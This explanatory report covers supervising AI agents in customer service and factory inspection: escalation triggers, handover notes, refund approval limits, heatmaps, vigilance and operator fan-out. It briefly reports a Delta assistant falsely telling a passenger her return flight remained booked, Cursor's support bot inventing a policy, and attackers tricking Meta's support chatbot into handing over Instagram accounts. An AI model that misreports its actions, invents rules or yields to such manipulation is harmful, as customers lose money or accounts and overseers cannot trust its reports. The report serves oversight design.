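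Other users read the reply on Reddit and took it for official policy. Several announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions before a company representative corrected the mistake about three hours later, according to dev.ua. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder, Michael Truell, confirming that no such policy existed. A software bug that affected slow connections had apparently caused the logouts. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the company fixed the bug, refunded the user who had raised the issue and began to label AI replies to support emails.

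The user had asked an ordinary question and received a clear, polite answer. An algorithm like Taobao's would have had no reason to escalate. The alarm should have come from the reply itself, because it stated a rule that appeared in none of the company's documents. An escalation at that point would also have told someone at Cursor about the bug. (A Canadian tribunal had already held Air Canada liable in 2024 for a discount rule that its chatbot invented.)

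A more serious failure became public in June 2026. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports on a notice in which Meta confirmed that for months attackers had repeatedly tricked its AI support chatbot into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. The attack worked on accounts without two-factor authentication, an extra check at login, and Meta has since fixed the fault. More than 20,000 accounts were affected, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*.

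Even a perfect detector of customer frustration would have missed this theft, because the person in the chat got what he wanted and the account's owner wasn't there. Judged by a low retrial rate or a high rating, the theft would have looked like good service.

### Choosing the triggers

These cases and the Taobao results suggest when an AI agent should hand a chat to a person:

| Trigger | Reason |
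|---|---|
| The request is, or becomes, something the AI agent has not reliably passed in tests | Early technical escalations at Taobao did not hurt ratings |
| The customer repeats a question or shows the first sign of annoyance | Emotional escalations came after about seven rounds, which was too late |
| Four rounds have passed without progress | Some customers become frustrated without showing it in their wording |
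| The AI agent is about to state a rule that it can't find in the company's documents | Cursor's invented policy |
| The customer asks for a person | The customer may know about a problem that no algorithm can detect |
| The next step would be costly or hard to undo | A later correction may not help |

The four-round limit is a starting point that each firm should adjust to its own chats. Customers who ask for a person should not have to justify the request. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect such customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

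More sensitive triggers cause more false alarms, but a false alarm does less harm in a chat than at an inspection station, where an inspector who wrongly overrules the model scraps a good part. A chat worker who takes over needlessly will probably still solve the problem, and the customer may even prefer talking to her. The main drawback is the time she spends, which limits how many chats she can supervise.

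A firm can find the right sensitivity for its alerts by triggering them earlier in a random half of its chats for a few weeks, then comparing ratings, retrials and workers' minutes per chat between the two halves. It should also record every takeover that a worker starts without an alert. At Taobao, these made up about a fifth of all escalations. Developers can use these cases to improve the algorithms, since in each one a person noticed a problem before the algorithms detected it.

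### What the worker needs to see

An AI agent's account of a chat can mislead the worker who takes over. In August 2026, a passenger with a return ticket asked Delta Air Lines' AI assistant to cancel only her outbound flight. It told her it had done so and that her flight home was still booked, but the refund record she posted lists both flights as cancelled (View from the Wing, *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe*, 2026). She said Delta's staff then told her they couldn't restore the trip, and that a new one-way ticket would cost her almost twice as much. The story rests on her account and the documents she published.

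If a worker had received a summary of that chat, it might well have repeated that the flight home was safe. In the Taobao example, a summary could have stated that the refund had gone through without any issue. The handover should therefore take facts from the booking or payment system and keep them separate from what the AI agent wrote. A useful note fits on a few lines:

- what the customer wants, in the customer's own words
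- what the company's records show now, including every change the AI agent has made
- anything the AI agent has promised
- what triggered the escalation
- what the worker still has to find out or decide

The full conversation should be one click away, but a worker with two other chats open won't have time to read twelve rounds of messages before her first reply. That reply should tell the customer that a person has taken over and show that she knows the problem. Otherwise the customer has to explain it again and may suspect that she is another machine.

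She also needs the authority to fix the problem. If Delta's staff really could not restore the ticket, even the best handover note would not have helped. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the staff would have had epistemic access without causal power. A firm should therefore require a person's approval before an AI agent does anything that the workers who take over from it can't undo.

### Actions that need approval

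Supervision matters more as AI agents begin to take actions as well as talk to customers. In December 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, updated its customer service software with AI agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

If a worker had to approve every refund, the AI agent would save little time. The rule from *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* can help to set a limit. With *q* as the chance that the AI agent is right, *r* as the chance that an error remains after review and *k* as the cost of a review, approval is worthwhile if the possible loss *L* is greater than

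*k* / (1 − *q* − *r*).

Suppose the AI agent gets 95% of refunds right, 1% are still wrong after a worker checks them, and each check costs 50 cents of the worker's time. If the firm counts the full amount of a wrong refund as lost, the limit is 0.50 / 0.04, or $12.50. If the AI agent improved to 98%, the limit would rise to $50.

The calculation assumes that errors are accidental. Someone who discovers that refunds under $12.50 go through without a check can ask for a hundred of them, so the shop also needs to cap refunds per customer and per day.

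Ordinary software can enforce some conditions without a person's judgment. For example, it can block any refund that exceeds what the customer paid, whatever the language model decides. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, reports on an AWS product called Greenlight that lets businesses set rules their AI agents cannot break. In the announcement, AWS's chief executive gave the example of a rule that an airline must rebook a family of four on the same flight. The product is new, and these are its vendor's claims.

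Fixed rules can't stop an AI agent from taking a permitted action that the customer didn't want. Cancelling a whole ticket, for example, is legitimate if the passenger asks for it. The agent should therefore state exactly what it is about to do and what the customer will pay, wait for the customer to agree, and reread the record afterwards before reporting success. This would probably have prevented the problem with the flight home.

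For the online shop, the controls could look like this:

| Action | Control |
|---|---|
| Report where a parcel is | None beforehand, with an audit of a sample |
| Refund up to the limit, to the original means of payment | Automatic, with caps per customer and per day |
| Refund above the limit | A worker approves it |
| Cancel an order that nobody can restore | The customer confirms the exact consequences, then a worker approves it |
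| Change a password, email address or bank account | An identity check outside the chat, which neither the AI agent nor the worker can skip |

The last control applies to workers too, because people can be fooled by a convincing story. If the AI agent had passed the requests at Meta to a person who had only the chat to judge them by, some of the attackers would probably still have succeeded.

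## Reviewing an AI's verdicts in product inspection

In product inspection, a person can check the AI's verdict before the product leaves the station, whereas a chat supervisor often steps in after the customer has read a bad message. The way the screen presents a verdict affects how often inspectors accept wrong verdicts or overturn right ones.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

Few experiments have tested this with factory workers. In the summer of 2021, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked everyone available on one shift at a Siemens factory in Switzerland to inspect photographs of printed circuit boards (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, 2024). Each worker had 35 minutes to inspect the same 200 images, 28 of which showed a board with a missing, wrong or faulty component.

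The workers saw each photograph next to a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI made mistakes, but not how many. About half of them, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas the AI had flagged as possible defects.

The AI had learned only from photographs of boards without defects. It scored each new board by how closely the board resembled those photographs, and the heatmap showed where it differed. Such a system can catch kinds of defects that nobody specified in advance, but dust or a change in lighting can also lower the score.

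The results come from 48 workers and 9,600 assessments:

| | AI alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards detected | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Right AI verdicts followed | | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Typical time per board | | 5.0 s | 4.9 s |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and made no clear difference to speed. With it, 19 of 26 workers outperformed the AI. Their average lead was only 0.7 points, and the AI made just five errors on these images, so this is weak evidence that such teams generally beat the AI alone.

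### Which overrides did the damage

Workers without heatmaps corrected an average of 4.3 of the AI's five wrong verdicts (three false alarms and two missed defects). But they also overturned 6.5% of its 195 right verdicts, or almost 13 boards, when the break-even rate was only about 2.2%. Workers with heatmaps corrected 4.8 errors on average and overturned fewer than three right verdicts. The heatmap prevented about ten wrongful overrides per worker and added only 0.5 corrections.

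The published rates imply that the average worker who saw only the AI's score rejected about eight good boards and passed four or five defective ones that the AI had flagged. Workers with heatmaps rejected fewer than one good board on average. They found nearly every defect the AI had missed but passed about two that it had caught, so their detection rate was no better than the AI's. Their balanced accuracy was slightly higher because they passed good boards that the AI had wrongly flagged.

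Senoner and colleagues excluded eight of the 56 participants under rules they had set in advance. Five of the six people who ran out of time had seen only the score. The exclusions don't explain the heatmap's advantage, which was 8.1 points with everyone included.

Every group at Siemens worked with the AI, so the experiment can't show whether workers inspected better with the score than alone. An online repeat of the task with 430 non-experts included a group without AI. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the heatmap. Participants who had the AI's help still did much worse than the AI itself.

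### When the highlight is in the wrong place

A highlight can also draw an inspector's attention away from the defect. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated inspection in a chocolate factory with 30 people from a university's participant pool. Each image showed a mould with 81 chocolate bars, and in two thirds of the images one bar had a fault. A message first gave a simulated AI's verdict, and participants then had five seconds to judge the mould. In half the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

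The researchers planted several kinds of AI error. In one kind, the AI correctly called the mould faulty, but the box marked an intact bar. These are the results of their second experiment, with a new group of 30, in which all the faults were fractures that were hard to see:

| What the AI did | Share of moulds | Human errors without boxes | Human errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged a faulty mould and marked the fault | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
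| Flagged a faulty mould but marked the wrong bar | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Passed a faulty mould | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% (no clear change) |
| Passed a good mould | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% (no clear change) |
| Flagged a good mould | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% (no clear change) |
| All moulds | 100% | 24.3% | 12.5% |

Boxes halved errors overall and shortened the average decision from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. But when a box marked an intact bar, participants often concluded that the whole mould was fine and overruled the AI's correct verdict. Eye tracking showed that they did so because they searched the rest of the mould for less time (1.6 seconds instead of 2.6) and looked at the real fault less often (in 54% of these cases instead of 75%).

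A person who accepted every verdict would have been wrong about 20% of the moulds. As at Siemens, participants did worse than the AI when they saw only its verdict and better when they also saw where it suspected a fault. In the first experiment, where many faults were easier to see, participants did better than the AI in both cases. Their error rates were 14.3% with the verdict alone and 8.7% when they also saw the suspected location. The verdict alone seems to be enough for people to outperform the AI when they can find the defect themselves.

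Among the faulty moulds that the AI flagged, a correctly placed box cut errors by 30.8 points and a misplaced one raised them by 24.8. If people always reacted this way, boxes would reduce errors on these moulds overall as long as fewer than about 55% of the boxes were misplaced. But they could still increase errors for one kind of defect. For example, if the boxes were right for every fracture and wrong for every air bubble, the factory would ship far more bars with air bubbles. The factory should therefore check the location of the boxes separately for each kind of defect.

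### Why heatmaps helped at Siemens

Explanations don't generally help a human-AI team outperform the human or the AI alone, whichever is better. In Berger and colleagues' analysis, teams that got explanations without feedback did worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical research, found that explanations had both good and bad effects.

Heatmaps probably helped at Siemens because workers could check them. When a heatmap marked a spot on a circuit board, workers could look at the picture of the faultless board to see whether a component was missing. People judging hotel reviews can't check highlighted words this way, because the words don't show whether the writer stayed at the hotel. The non-experts online could also compare two pictures, and heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the factory workers'. Experience still mattered when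 the AI was wrong. With heatmaps, the factory workers overruled 96.9% of its errors and the non-experts 79.1%.

Senoner and colleagues also tested 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays without a picture of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but in a different way. Radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the AI's right verdicts (82.1%, versus 72.4% without heatmaps) and overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% versus 57.7%). The heatmaps seem to have made the AI more convincing whether or not it was right.

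The Siemens result also depends on the comparison, which was between heatmaps and a score with no location. A low score alone is hard to use, because the worker has to search the whole board and may decide that the AI was wrong if she finds nothing. The pooled analyses instead compare teams with the better of the human or the AI alone.

A heatmap can mark a real irregularity that isn't a defect, so the inspector needs to know what counts as a defect. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), testers looked for visual defects in video games. When the AI described an image correctly but drew the wrong conclusion, testers who had both the AI and detailed information about defects did best, but they were right only 54.6% of the time. A catalogue with photographs of acceptable and unacceptable marks could give inspectors similar information.

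### Long shifts, rare defects and reliable machines

The Siemens task took about 17 minutes at five seconds a board, and 14% of the boards were defective. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that this defect rate is higher than workers would normally see. An inspector on an ordinary shift works for hours and may see very few defects.

Attention fades during such work, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948), people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three half-hours, so most of the decline happened within the first hour.

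People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in a short session. This low-prevalence effect occurs because people who almost never find anything learn to stop searching sooner. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find a tool among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

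A good AI can make a reviewer less careful, which researchers call automation complacency. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the worse one. Recruiting differs from product inspection, but Müller and colleagues cite similar findings from X-ray reading. In one mammography study, when the computer marked a healthy area in an image that showed cancer elsewhere, readers tended to conclude that the patient was healthy. In another, computer marks helped less able readers but made the most able ones perform worse.

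At Siemens, by contrast, the workers without heatmaps trusted the AI too little. But they had used it for only a few minutes, and might become less careful after several months with a model that is nearly always right.

### What a flag means when defects are rare

Suppose the Siemens AI moved to a line where one board in 1,000 is defective. It would still detect 92.9% of the defective boards and wrongly flag 1.7% of the good ones. With *p* as the share of boards that are defective, *d* as the detection rate and *f* as the share of good boards it flags, the share of flagged boards that are really defective is

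*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Out of 100,000 boards, 100 are defective and the AI flags 93 of them. It also flags about 1,742 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 93 of the 1,835 flagged boards, or 5%, are defective.

| Defective boards on the line | Flagged boards that are really defective |
|---|---|
| 14% (as in the experiment) | 90% |
| 1% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

The AI is equally good in all three rows, but on the last line 19 of every 20 flags would be false, and an inspector could easily start dismissing them by habit. For half of the flagged boards on that line to be defective, the AI would have to flag fewer than one good board in 1,000.

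Flagging still makes the inspector's task easier, because defects are about 50 times as common among the flagged boards as on the whole line. Among the boards the AI passes, only seven in about 98,000 are defective.

### Which items to review

Reviewing all 100,000 boards at five seconds each would take the inspector about 139 hours. She would spend 136 of them on boards the AI has passed and could find at most seven defects there, or one for every 19 hours of searching. She would probably miss some of those because of the low-prevalence effect. If she wrongly rejects 0.3% of the good boards she checks, she would also scrap almost 300. Reviewing everything makes sense only when a missed defect is extremely costly or the AI is still unproven.

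Reviewing only the flagged boards takes about two and a half hours. She can't catch any of the seven defects the AI missed, because she never sees those boards, and each time she passes a flagged board she may release a real defect. The Siemens workers with heatmaps passed about 7% of the defective boards that the AI had flagged. At that rate she would release another seven, doubling the number of defective boards that leave the factory. She would also save nearly all of the 1,742 good boards the AI flagged from being scrapped. Ignoring her time, the review is worthwhile unless a defective board that reaches a customer costs more than about 250 times as much as a scrapped good one.

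*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system tried at a kitchen appliance factory in Turkey. A robot arm moves a camera over each cooker hood while an AI looks for surface defects. The screen marks suspicious areas, an alarm sounds, and an operator decides whether to accept the hood. Checking a hood took 61 seconds instead of 82, and the station needed one operator instead of three. Operators also found the work less mentally demanding.

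The AI was only about 85% accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it marked the lit icons on the buttons as damage. Ünal and colleagues, who developed the system, considered this acceptable because the operator checks every marked area. That check can correct false alarms, but it can't catch a scratch the AI missed. Operators also looked at the hoods 82% less often than before, so they were less likely to notice such a scratch themselves. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many defects the AI misses, which a factory would need to know before cutting the number of operators. The factory should also fix the problem with the icons quickly, since operators who learn to ignore alarms on white hoods may ignore a real one.

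A factory can instead send the inspector the items with the least certain verdicts, those scoring just above or below the AI's threshold. For the circuit boards, these might be boards that score between 85 and 95. She would see some of the defective boards the AI narrowly passed and some of the good ones it narrowly rejected, but could not overturn its clearest verdicts. This works only if the AI's errors mostly fall within that range. An item with a defect on the side of the housing that faces away from the camera can get a perfect score, so the factory also needs to send her a small random sample of items outside the range.

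In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) propose a similar mix after two years of work with car, aerospace and coating companies. The AI checks production continuously, and people step in to respond to its alerts or make spot checks. If the AI is unsure about an item, the screen could show similar items that the AI and human inspectors have already judged. A timeline of the inspectors' corrections could reveal faults that recur at regular intervals. Oppermann and colleagues have not yet tested these design ideas in a factory.

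On most lines where defects are rare, it's best to start by reviewing a random sample and the items the AI classifies with low confidence. If scrapped goods are expensive, the inspector should also review items the AI rejects with high confidence, under a stricter rule for passing them. The system could require her to look at the highlighted area, compare it with a faultless item and tap the reason for the false alarm, such as dust or a reflection. If she can't find a reason, a second inspector decides. This rule targets the costliest mistake at Siemens, where workers passed a flagged board when they saw nothing wrong with it.

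### Judging before or after seeing the AI's verdict

An inspector who sees the AI's verdict first can work faster but may search less carefully. If she judges first, she has to search the whole item, and her judgment is independent of the AI's.

Suppose an inspector misses 20% of defects alone and the AI misses 7%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 1.4% of defects. In practice, both tend to miss faint scratches, so the true figure would be between 1.4% and 7%. Rejecting every item that either of them rejects would also add up their false alarms. If she rejects 2% of good items and the AI rejects 1.7%, the factory would scrap about 3.7% of good items. It should therefore have the items on which they disagree inspected again, this time with the heatmap.

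Some evidence supports having inspectors judge an item before they see the AI's verdict. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* mentions an AI for detecting bleeding in the skull that worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, some workers became more accurate than the AI, but everyone answered before seeing its recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether the order helped.

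Having inspectors judge an item before they see the AI's verdict takes more time, so it suits products for which a missed defect could injure someone, or the small group of uncertain items. Showing the verdict and heatmap first suits fast lines where a defect is obvious once someone points to it. A factory can compare the two by choosing the order at random for each batch and measuring missed defects, false rejects and seconds per item.

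### Rotating inspectors

Mackworth's results suggest that inspectors should change tasks after about half an hour. The next task should be a different kind of work, such as loading parts or repairing rejected ones, because another inspection screen would make the same demands on their attention. Inspectors could also work some inspection turns without the AI, which would keep up the skills they need to overrule it.

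Watching a pointer is duller than most inspection work, so a half-hour limit may be too cautious. The factory can check by comparing how many known defects inspectors miss in each half-hour of a turn. If misses don't increase, longer turns are fine and avoid unnecessary handovers. If inspectors miss many defects from the first minutes, rotation won't help much. The more likely causes are rare defects or too much trust in the AI, and the factory should change which items it sends inspectors or when they see the AI's verdict.

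## Setting how many robots or chats one person supervises

One operator may supervise several robots, and one customer service worker may handle several chats at once. Fan-out is the largest number of robots or conversations one person can attend to. If a factory assigns an operator too many robots, some sit idle until she can attend to them, but if it assigns too few, it pays for more of her attention than the robots require.

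### The simple formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate fan-out from two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot works acceptably after someone last attended to it. *Interaction effort* is, roughly, how long a person needs to get it going again. Each robot takes up this share of the person's time:

interaction effort / (neglect time + interaction effort).

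Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, is 1 divided by the share of that person's time each robot takes. Suppose each robot runs for 20 minutes on average before it needs help, and helping it takes the operator two minutes. Each robot then takes up 2 of every 22 minutes, so the operator can supervise 22/2 = 11 robots.

A more autonomous robot leaves its operator more free time, and *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes a trend towards using that time to manage more robots. But a longer neglect time, the time a robot can be left alone, isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot can be left alone for longer because it takes more time to reach the next obstacle. A robot that needs elaborate instructions may also run for longer, but the operator could spend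 all the time she saves on writing them.

Eleven is also an upper limit, because the operator reaches it only if each robot stops just as she finishes helping the one before. Ten robots would then always be running while she helped the eleventh.

### Adding the time robots spend waiting

In practice, two robots may stop within a minute of each other, and one has to wait. The standard model for this is a *finite-source queue*, which has a fixed number of machines and one person who helps them one at a time. In its simplest form, running times and intervention times both follow exponential distributions. A running robot is then as likely to stop in the next minute if the operator has just fixed it as if it has been running for hours. Most interventions are short, but a few take much longer than average.

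Let *N* be the number of robots and *r* the average intervention time divided by the average running time, here 2/20 = 0.1. When *n* robots are down, the other *N* − *n* can still stop, so having *n* + 1 robots down is (*N* − *n*)*r* times as likely as having *n* down. All the probabilities must add up to 1, so the chance that no robot is down and the operator is free is

*P*₀ = 1 / Σ [*N*! / (*N* − *n*)!] × *r*^*n*, summed from *n* = 0 to *N*.

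For two robots, the sum is 1 + 0.2 + 0.02 = 1.22, so the operator is free 82% of the time and busy 18%. In the long run, she fixes robots as often as they stop, so the average number running is her busy share divided by *r*, or 0.18/0.1 = 1.8 of the two robots.

The same calculation for larger groups gives these averages:

| Robots per operator | Operator busy | Each robot running | Wait for the operator | Robots running |
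|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 91% | none | 0.9 |
| 3 | 27% | 89% | 0.4 min | 2.7 |
| 7 | 59% | 84% | 1.7 min | 5.9 |
| 11 | 84% | 76% | 4.3 min | 8.4 |
| 15 | 96% | 64% | 9.1 min | 9.6 |

With eleven robots, each one stands still for nearly a quarter of the time. Going from seven robots to eleven raises the average number running by only about 2.5. One operator can keep at most ten running on average, however many the factory buys, because at ten she is busy all the time.

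### How long an intervention really takes

The formula and the queue both treat the intervention time as fixed. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested this in 2004 with simulated robots. Eight people at a time competed for prizes by steering robots through mazes to find ten hidden targets. They had 18 robots each, more than they could use, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number that were moving. All the robots had the same controls but dealt with obstacles differently:

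| Type of robot | Fan-out, many obstacles | Fan-out, fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and tries to continue | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, varied sixfold depending on the robot and the maze, so a factory can't simply copy another plant's ratio of robots to supervisors. It also fell from 5.11 to 3.97 for the planning robots when a smaller display forced people to scroll.

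Olsen and Wood couldn't observe how much attention each robot took, so they inferred it by dividing the time a robot stayed active after a command by the fan-out. If the formula was right, the result should have been the same for all robots with the same controls. It was roughly constant in the first two rounds, but not when they varied the robots' speed. People kept 1.6 of the fastest bouncing robots moving and 4.4 of the slowest, but each of the slowest took 39% more effort than each of the fastest.

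The researchers attribute the extra effort to monitoring and switching. Before solving a robot's problem, a supervisor has to work out which robot needs help and recall what it was doing, and both take longer with more robots. If this adds a minute to each two-minute intervention in the housing cells, the simple formula gives seven robots instead of eleven. In the queueing model, each robot then runs 74% of the time with seven robots and 58% with eleven.

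The fast robots also show why a factory shouldn't try to maximise fan-out. Their fan-out was much lower than that of the slow robots, but they moved five times as fast. Multiplying speed by the number moving gives about 80% more ground covered in the same time.

A supplier's figure for the time between faults may overstate how long workers will leave a robot alone. Olsen and Wood measured how long a robot could run with nobody in charge, and this was consistently longer than people actually left it alone, because they stepped in when they saw a dead end ahead or didn't trust the robot. The experiments may still overstate how many robots one person can supervise through a working shift, since nobody steered the robots for more than two hours and the simulated robots never crashed or broke down. Before the experiments offered prizes, some participants kept far fewer robots moving than they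 seemed capable of.

Experiments in manufacturing are scarcer. *Productivity assessment in multi-human multi-robot manufacturing teams* (Di Matteo, Capponi and colleagues, 2026) found 330 journal articles from the past decade on mixed teams of people and robots, of which only about 16% explicitly dealt with industry. *From Human-Human to Human-Machine Cooperation in Manufacturing 4.0* (Habib, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which one person planned production on a partly simulated line and also supplied it using two mobile robots. In a second arrangement, two people shared these tasks and a third assessed their performance. People reported less time pressure and physical demand when they shared the work, as expected when each had less to do. This result doesn't show that the line produced enough extra to pay for more people.

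### The cost of being wrong

The best number of robots depends on what an idle robot costs. Suppose the operator costs $40 an hour and each robot $10 an hour, whether or not it is running. The queue gives these costs for each hour that a robot runs:

| Robots per operator | Two-minute interventions | Three-minute interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20.64 | $22.67 |
| 7 | $18.61 | $21.37 |
| 9 | $17.89 | $21.81 |
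| 11 | $17.93 | $23.40 |

If interventions take two minutes, ten robots per operator is cheapest, at $17.82, but seven costs only 4% more. If interventions take three minutes, seven is cheapest and eleven costs nearly 10% more. A factory that isn't sure how long interventions take therefore risks less by starting with too few robots per operator than with too many. This comparison would change if robots were much cheaper or operators much more expensive.

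### Faults the queue leaves out

The queue model assumes that robots stop independently, but a crate of bent blanks or a network failure can stop them all at once. If the supervisor restarts them one by one and each restart takes two minutes, the last of seven robots is running again after 14 minutes, and the factory loses 56 robot-minutes. With eleven robots, the last restarts after 22 minutes, and the factory loses 132 robot-minutes. If the screen grouped alarms by likely cause, she might replace the bent blanks first instead of restarting each robot only for it to stop again.

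Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the simple formula also ignores false alarms. If each robot raised one false alarm for every real fault and the operator needed half a minute to dismiss it, she would spend 2.5 minutes of every 22 on each robot, and the limit would fall from eleven robots to eight.

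A robot can also fail without stopping. A gripper that scratches the far side of housings raises no alarm, so the robot counts as running while it produces scrap. An operator who is helping another robot is even less likely to notice. The factory should therefore treat neglect time as ending at the first bad housing, even if the robot keeps running.

Di Matteo and colleagues warn that dividing attention among several robots increases mental demands and the risk of fatigue. As fatigue builds over a shift, an operator who needs two minutes per fault in the morning may need three by late afternoon, and the queue of waiting robots grows by a larger proportion than her time per fault. The robots' average waiting time for the whole day would hide this, so the factory should calculate it for each hour.

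### What Figure reported from BMW

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment of the company's Figure 02 humanoid robot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Two robots (Assembly Magazine, 2025) picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture for welding. By Figure's own count, they loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours.

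Figure counted an intervention whenever a person had to pause or reset a robot. Its goal was zero interventions per shift, but it did not report how many occurred. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* confirms that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars and announces a new task for its successor, but does not report the number of interventions either.

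Without the number of interventions each robot needs per shift, outsiders can't work out how many of these robots one person could supervise. If an intervention took ten minutes, one person could supervise 60 robots that each needed one intervention per ten-hour shift, but only six if each needed ten.

The definition of an intervention matters as much as the number of interventions. Figure's definition would not count a worker straightening a part by hand without pausing or resetting the robot, or someone guiding the robot remotely, although both would take up a person's time. Figure aimed for the robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles. At the required 84 seconds per cycle, a ten-hour shift allows about 428 cycles, so even a 99% success rate would leave about four failed loads.

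A factory considering such a robot should ask the supplier for a record of every time a person attended to it, on site or remotely, and how many minutes each took. It should also ask how many hours the robot was scheduled to work. The reported parts amount to about 24 sets of three per hour of running time, while an 84-second cycle would allow almost 43. The robots may have waited for help, for parts or for the rest of the line, and only waiting for help would affect how many robots one person can supervise.

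### How many chats at once

A chat worker can also answer one customer while another is typing. In *When More Is Less*, Goes, Ilk and colleagues (2017) studied how this affects customers at a large American service company. They combined server logs, which show how many chats a worker had open, with transcripts and customer surveys. A system assigned the chats automatically, so workers didn't choose how many to handle.

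Customers couldn't see how many chats the worker had open, but *When More Is Less* found that multitasking led to longer delays during the chat and fewer solved problems. Both made customers less satisfied, though some minded more than others. Chats were assigned automatically, so the results are less likely to merely reflect which workers took on more chats. But workers have more chats open at busy times, when customers may also have different problems, so part of the effect could come from the time of day.

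The queue can show where the delays come from. In a hypothetical example, a customer takes 60 seconds to answer and the worker needs 30 seconds to read and reply. The simple formula divides the 90-second total by the worker's 30 seconds, which gives 3 chats per worker.

| Chats open | Average time until a reply | Replies per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 s | 40 |
| 2 | 40 s | 72 |
| 3 | 54 s | 95 |
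| 4 | 73 s | 109 |

A fourth chat lets the worker send 14 more replies an hour, but every customer waits 19 seconds longer for each reply. In a chat with six replies, that adds almost two minutes. The calculation leaves out that the worker also has to remember four problems instead of three. If this leads her to make more mistakes, some customers will have to contact the company again, and the extra replies will bring no gain. The company should therefore count solved problems per hour instead of chats or replies.

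### Escalations that arrive together

A supervisor of AI agents has less control over when work arrives, since several chats can need her at once. If she gets 12 escalations an hour and spends four minutes on each, she is busy for 48 minutes, so she has enough time on average. No customer would wait if the escalations arrived exactly five minutes apart.

If escalations arrive at random and vary in length as the robot interventions do, customers wait 16 minutes on average. If four supervisors share one queue with four times as many escalations, the average wait falls to about three minutes, because one supervisor is often free when another is busy.

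Sharing doesn't help much when the escalations have a common cause. If a payment system fails and all 48 of the hour's escalations arrive evenly over ten minutes, customers wait 17 minutes on average and the last one waits 34. Both waits are longer than the 15 minutes California will allow from 2027 before a business has to call back a customer who asks for a person. At Taobao, many customers had already lost patience by the time of an emotional escalation, so making them queue then would probably do even more harm.

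When workers are busy almost all the time, a small change in staffing makes a large difference to waiting times. In an example from the trade publication CMSWire, one additional worker cuts the average wait for an answer from 209 seconds to 75, although the share of time workers are busy falls only from 97% to 94%. An online shop could get the same effect without hiring by having some workers stop taking new chats as soon as escalations start to queue. It could also send customers a notice about the failed payment system instead of letting the AI agent start new chats about it.

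### A procedure for setting the ratio

1. **Measure interventions under normal conditions.** For several weeks, the factory records when each robot stops or starts making bad parts, when the operator arrives and when the robot works properly again. It counts walking to the robot and finding out what went wrong as part of the intervention. The online shop does the same for escalations, including the time a worker needs to read the chat. Both should keep the individual times, since a few very long cases or several in a row matter more than the average suggests.

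2. **Cap the operator's busy time.** A reasonable starting point is about 60%, which means seven robots in the housing example. If interventions then take a minute longer than expected, she is busy 77% of the time and can still cope. With eleven robots, the same mistake would take her from 84% to 96%. The cap has to include her other duties, so an operator who spends a quarter of her shift fetching material has much less time for robots.

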